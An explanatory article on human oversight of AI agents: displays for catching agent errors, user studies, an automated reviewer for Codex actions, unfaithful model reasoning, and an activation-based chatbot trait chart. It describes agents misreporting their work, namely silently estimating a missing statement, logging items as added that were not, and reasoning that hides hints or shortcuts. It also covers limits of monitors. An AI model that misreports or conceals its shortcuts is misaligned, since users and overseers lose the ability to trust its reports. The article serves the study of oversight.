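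Suppose a user asks an agent to add up her company's spending from 12 monthly bank statements and email the total to her accountant. September's statement isn't in the folder. The other 11 come to $41,800, so the agent uses their average, $3,800, for September and gets $45,600. But she bought equipment that month and spent $9,000, so the correct total is $50,800. The agent's final report to her is "Total spending: $45,600. Sent to your accountant." It doesn't mention the missing statement or the estimate.

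| Display | What it might show | Would she find the gap? |
|---|---|---|
| Plan for approval | "Open the 12 statements, add up spending, email the total" | No, because the agent hasn't opened the folder yet |
| Live activity view | "September.pdf: file not found", for a few seconds | Only if she is watching |
| Summary of reasoning | "Calculated the total from the statements" | Only if the summary mentions it |
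| Approval card for the email | The accountant's address and the total | No |
| Final report with links | Links to 11 statements | Only if she counts them |
| Full log | One line among several hundred | Only if she reads that far |
| Checklist of requirements and assumptions | "All 12 statements read" left unticked, and "September estimated from other months" | Yes |

Links to sources let users check what an agent's report contains. For example, a user can open a linked statement and see whether the agent copied a figure correctly. But links can't reveal that a file is missing, because there is nothing to link to. A checklist of what the job requires can reveal the gap, because any work the agent didn't do stays unchecked.

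The checklist has to be based on a record of which files the agent opened, because an agent that omits the problem from its report could also tick the wrong box. Ordinary software can compare the two without AI. The best place for the unticked box is on the approval card, where she would see it before the wrong total reached her accountant.

### Do people catch the mistakes?

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three small studies of displays like these. The studies used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research interface for an agent that works in a web browser. Users can edit the agent's plan, watch it work, take over the browser and approve actions it can't undo.

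In the first study, 12 employees of a large technology company ran three tasks at the same time. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults, people and agent together failed in 1 of 9 attempts to put the right pizza in a shopping cart, 5 of 10 attempts to collect a set of recipes, and 10 of 12 attempts to work out the savings from annual aquarium passes.

The aquarium task went wrong in much the same way as the bank statements. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none got the correct answer. In the failed pizza attempt, the participant had also ordered garlic puffs and fries. The agent's log listed three items as added, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser contained only two. An agent's log of its own actions can therefore be wrong. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't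 using the official website and decided, "I'm just gonna trust it."

The second study had 12 participants, eight of them from the first. They judged whether an agent's finished answers were correct, using three displays:

- **Flowchart** showed the agent's main steps in order.
- **Citation** showed the answer with a short justification, in which people could click on claims to see the supporting screenshots.
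- **Specification** showed a checklist of requirements and a list of the agent's assumptions.

The full log was always available too. Each display came with two wrong answers and one right one.

| Display | Correct judgements of wrong answers | Correct judgements of right answers | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 | 11 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 12 of 23 | 10 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
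| Specification | 15 of 23 | 12 of 12 | 8.7 minutes |

The checklist did best and took longest. This is weak evidence, because each display came with different questions and the checklist's may have been easier. The times also include time spent thinking aloud.

People who accepted wrong answers often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart encourages this mistake, since "open statements, add up, send" is a sensible procedure even when one statement is missing. Others accepted an answer because it came with evidence, and some didn't look at every screenshot. One participant preferred the checklist because it showed what the agent couldn't find, while the other displays conveyed unjustified confidence.

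The checklist had drawbacks too. Some participants felt lost without the order of events, and they went back to the full log eight times with the checklist, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citations. The researchers also made the displays by hand and ticked a requirement whenever the agent's log recorded it as complete, even if it wasn't, so the checklist would have repeated the mistake about the fries.

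For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the checklist and assumptions with more information about the process. Another 12 people used the new interface. They found errors faster, by 0.65 standard deviations, but their accuracy hardly improved (by 0.18). When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right, by 0.85 standard deviations. With so few people, these figures could be far off, and the study might have missed a useful gain in accuracy.

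Users will still need to review the work of better agents, because people often can't specify a job fully in advance. The aquarium's prices varied by day, and participants who noticed disagreed about whether to use the average, the highest or the weekend price. Only two noticed that the agent had assumed they didn't live in Washington State, where residents pay a different price. Users would find it exhausting to answer questions about every such choice, though participants wanted more clarifying questions, preferably all at once. One participant suggested listing the agent's assumptions in order of importance. In the bank example, the September estimate would then appear above a note about how the agent rounded the cents.

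### Do people keep reading approvals?

The three studies don't report how often participants approved a request without reading it. OpenAI has described the problem among users of Codex, which by default can edit files and run commands in a chosen folder but must ask before going further. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that some users approve commands they don't fully understand, because they are tired of reviewing or lack the expertise. Others switch to a mode with no restrictions. Inside OpenAI, a "sizable minority" had allowed every command that begins with "python", which permits almost anything. The company gives no figure for how common unread approvals are.

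Its solution is to have a separate AI agent review the requests. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed within the permitted limits and 720 would have required the user's approval. The reviewing agent approved 713 of these and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue in four of the seven refused cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

These numbers help explain why people stop reading. Reading all 720 requests at 20 seconds each would take a user four hours, and she would find seven to refuse if she agreed with the reviewing agent. She is much more likely to read three requests carefully, especially if she knows each has already failed a check.

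But the reviewing agent makes mistakes. In tests with invented cases where the agent went too far, for example by deleting something irreversibly, the reviewing agent refused 90.3% of the actions. It stopped 99.3% of attacks that used instructions hidden in a document or website. Trębacz and colleagues also found ways to mislead it. It reviews only actions that cross the limits, so it would not see the agent read 11 statements and estimate the twelfth if that all happened inside the permitted folder. It would see the email, but would probably approve it, because the user had asked the agent to send it and the reviewing agent checks permissions rather than whether the work is right.

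Many interfaces also let users choose to skip approvals. OpenAI offers an "Always allow" option for some actions in connected apps, though not for those that need an additional safety review. Skipping approval is reasonable when an agent reads a calendar, but when it sends email, the user would lose the last chance to catch an error such as a wrong total.

### What written reasoning leaves out

Some agents show the reasoning that the language model writes before it acts. As with the driving models, the stated reason may be convincing and still not be the one that produced the action.

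In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave language models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favoured a particular answer. When a model changed its answer to match the hint, its reasoning should have mentioned the hint, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did so only 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1's 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint also tended to be longer, so length doesn't show that reasoning is honest. Both models are now old, and the percentages may be quite different for current ones.

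Training can make the omissions worse. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The model openly discussed 61% fewer shortcuts, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone reading the reasoning would have seen fewer admissions and might have concluded that the model was behaving much better than it was. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

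A problem mentioned in an agent's reasoning is worth following up, but the lack of any mention is much weaker evidence that nothing went wrong. Suppose one job in ten runs into an obstacle, and the agent never reports an obstacle that didn't occur. If its reasoning mentions 90% of the obstacles, about 1% of the jobs with no mention contain a hidden one (0.01 ÷ 0.91). If it mentions only 60%, the figure is about 4% (0.04 ÷ 0.94). Reasoning that mentions no obstacle would look the same in both cases, so the user can't tell from reading it which kind of agent she has.

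An agent's written reasoning can leave out something the user needs to know, and a summary can omit it even when the reasoning includes it. The user would do better to use the text to decide where to look, and then check the files, the sent email or the shopping cart itself.

### A chart of a chatbot's traits

Researchers at the MIT Media Lab have tried measuring activity inside the model's network instead of relying on what the model says. *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) describes an interface for people who write instructions for their own chatbot. Before the chatbot's first reply, a circular chart shows how empathetic, honest, toxic or sycophantic (too ready to flatter and agree) it is likely to be. In MIT News' *3 Questions* (2026), Pataranutaporn compares this to "a brain scan for AI" and says the aim is to let people fix problems while they are still designing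 the chatbot.

To measure empathy, the researchers had a small language model answer the same questions under instructions to be caring and under instructions to be detached. They averaged the network's internal activity over each set of answers and subtracted one average from the other. The result, *b*, is a direction in the network's activity that corresponds to empathy. When a user writes new instructions, the interface records the activity at their end, *a*, and calculates how far it points in that direction:

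score = (*a* · *b*) / ‖*b*‖

The interface then rescales the scores so that people can compare traits on one chart.

In an online study, 80 people designed a chatbot to give emotional support and could talk to it for ten minutes. Some also saw a chart, which they rated 5.98 out of 7 for helpfulness. Their trust in the chatbot averaged 5.60 out of 7, compared with 5.13 for people who didn't see the chart. But they felt no better able to predict unintended behaviour. They also revised their instructions about as often as the others and ended up with similar chatbots.

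The chart therefore seems to have increased trust without improving prediction. The increase in trust is uncertain, because the difference between the groups at the end was only just significant (p = 0.042) and the change in trust over the session didn't differ reliably between them.

Karny and colleagues did not test whether the chart made people's predictions more accurate, because they asked participants to predict the traits only before it appeared. These predictions differed from the chart's scores on 11 of 15 traits, and participants tended to expect more honesty and less sycophancy than the scores indicated. The researchers conclude that people misjudge how their chatbots will behave, but they compared the predictions with the chart's scores, not with what the chatbots went on to write. They also acknowledge that converting people's ratings to the chart's scale may have exaggerated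 the differences.

The scores also track some traits better than others. The researchers had another AI model write instructions that expressed each trait at five levels, then checked whether the scores rose with the level. The level explained 73% to 90% of the variation in scores for traits such as empathy and toxicity, 56% to 57% for sycophancy and encouragement, and only 34% for hallucination (making things up). One participant had asked for truth and honesty, saw on the chart that the chatbot gave them little priority, and then received false information from it. The chart's warning may have been correct. To test whether its warnings are usually correct, researchers could show the chart to half of the participants, ask all of them to predict how the chatbot will respond to someone with a dangerous plan, and compare their predictions with its actual replies.
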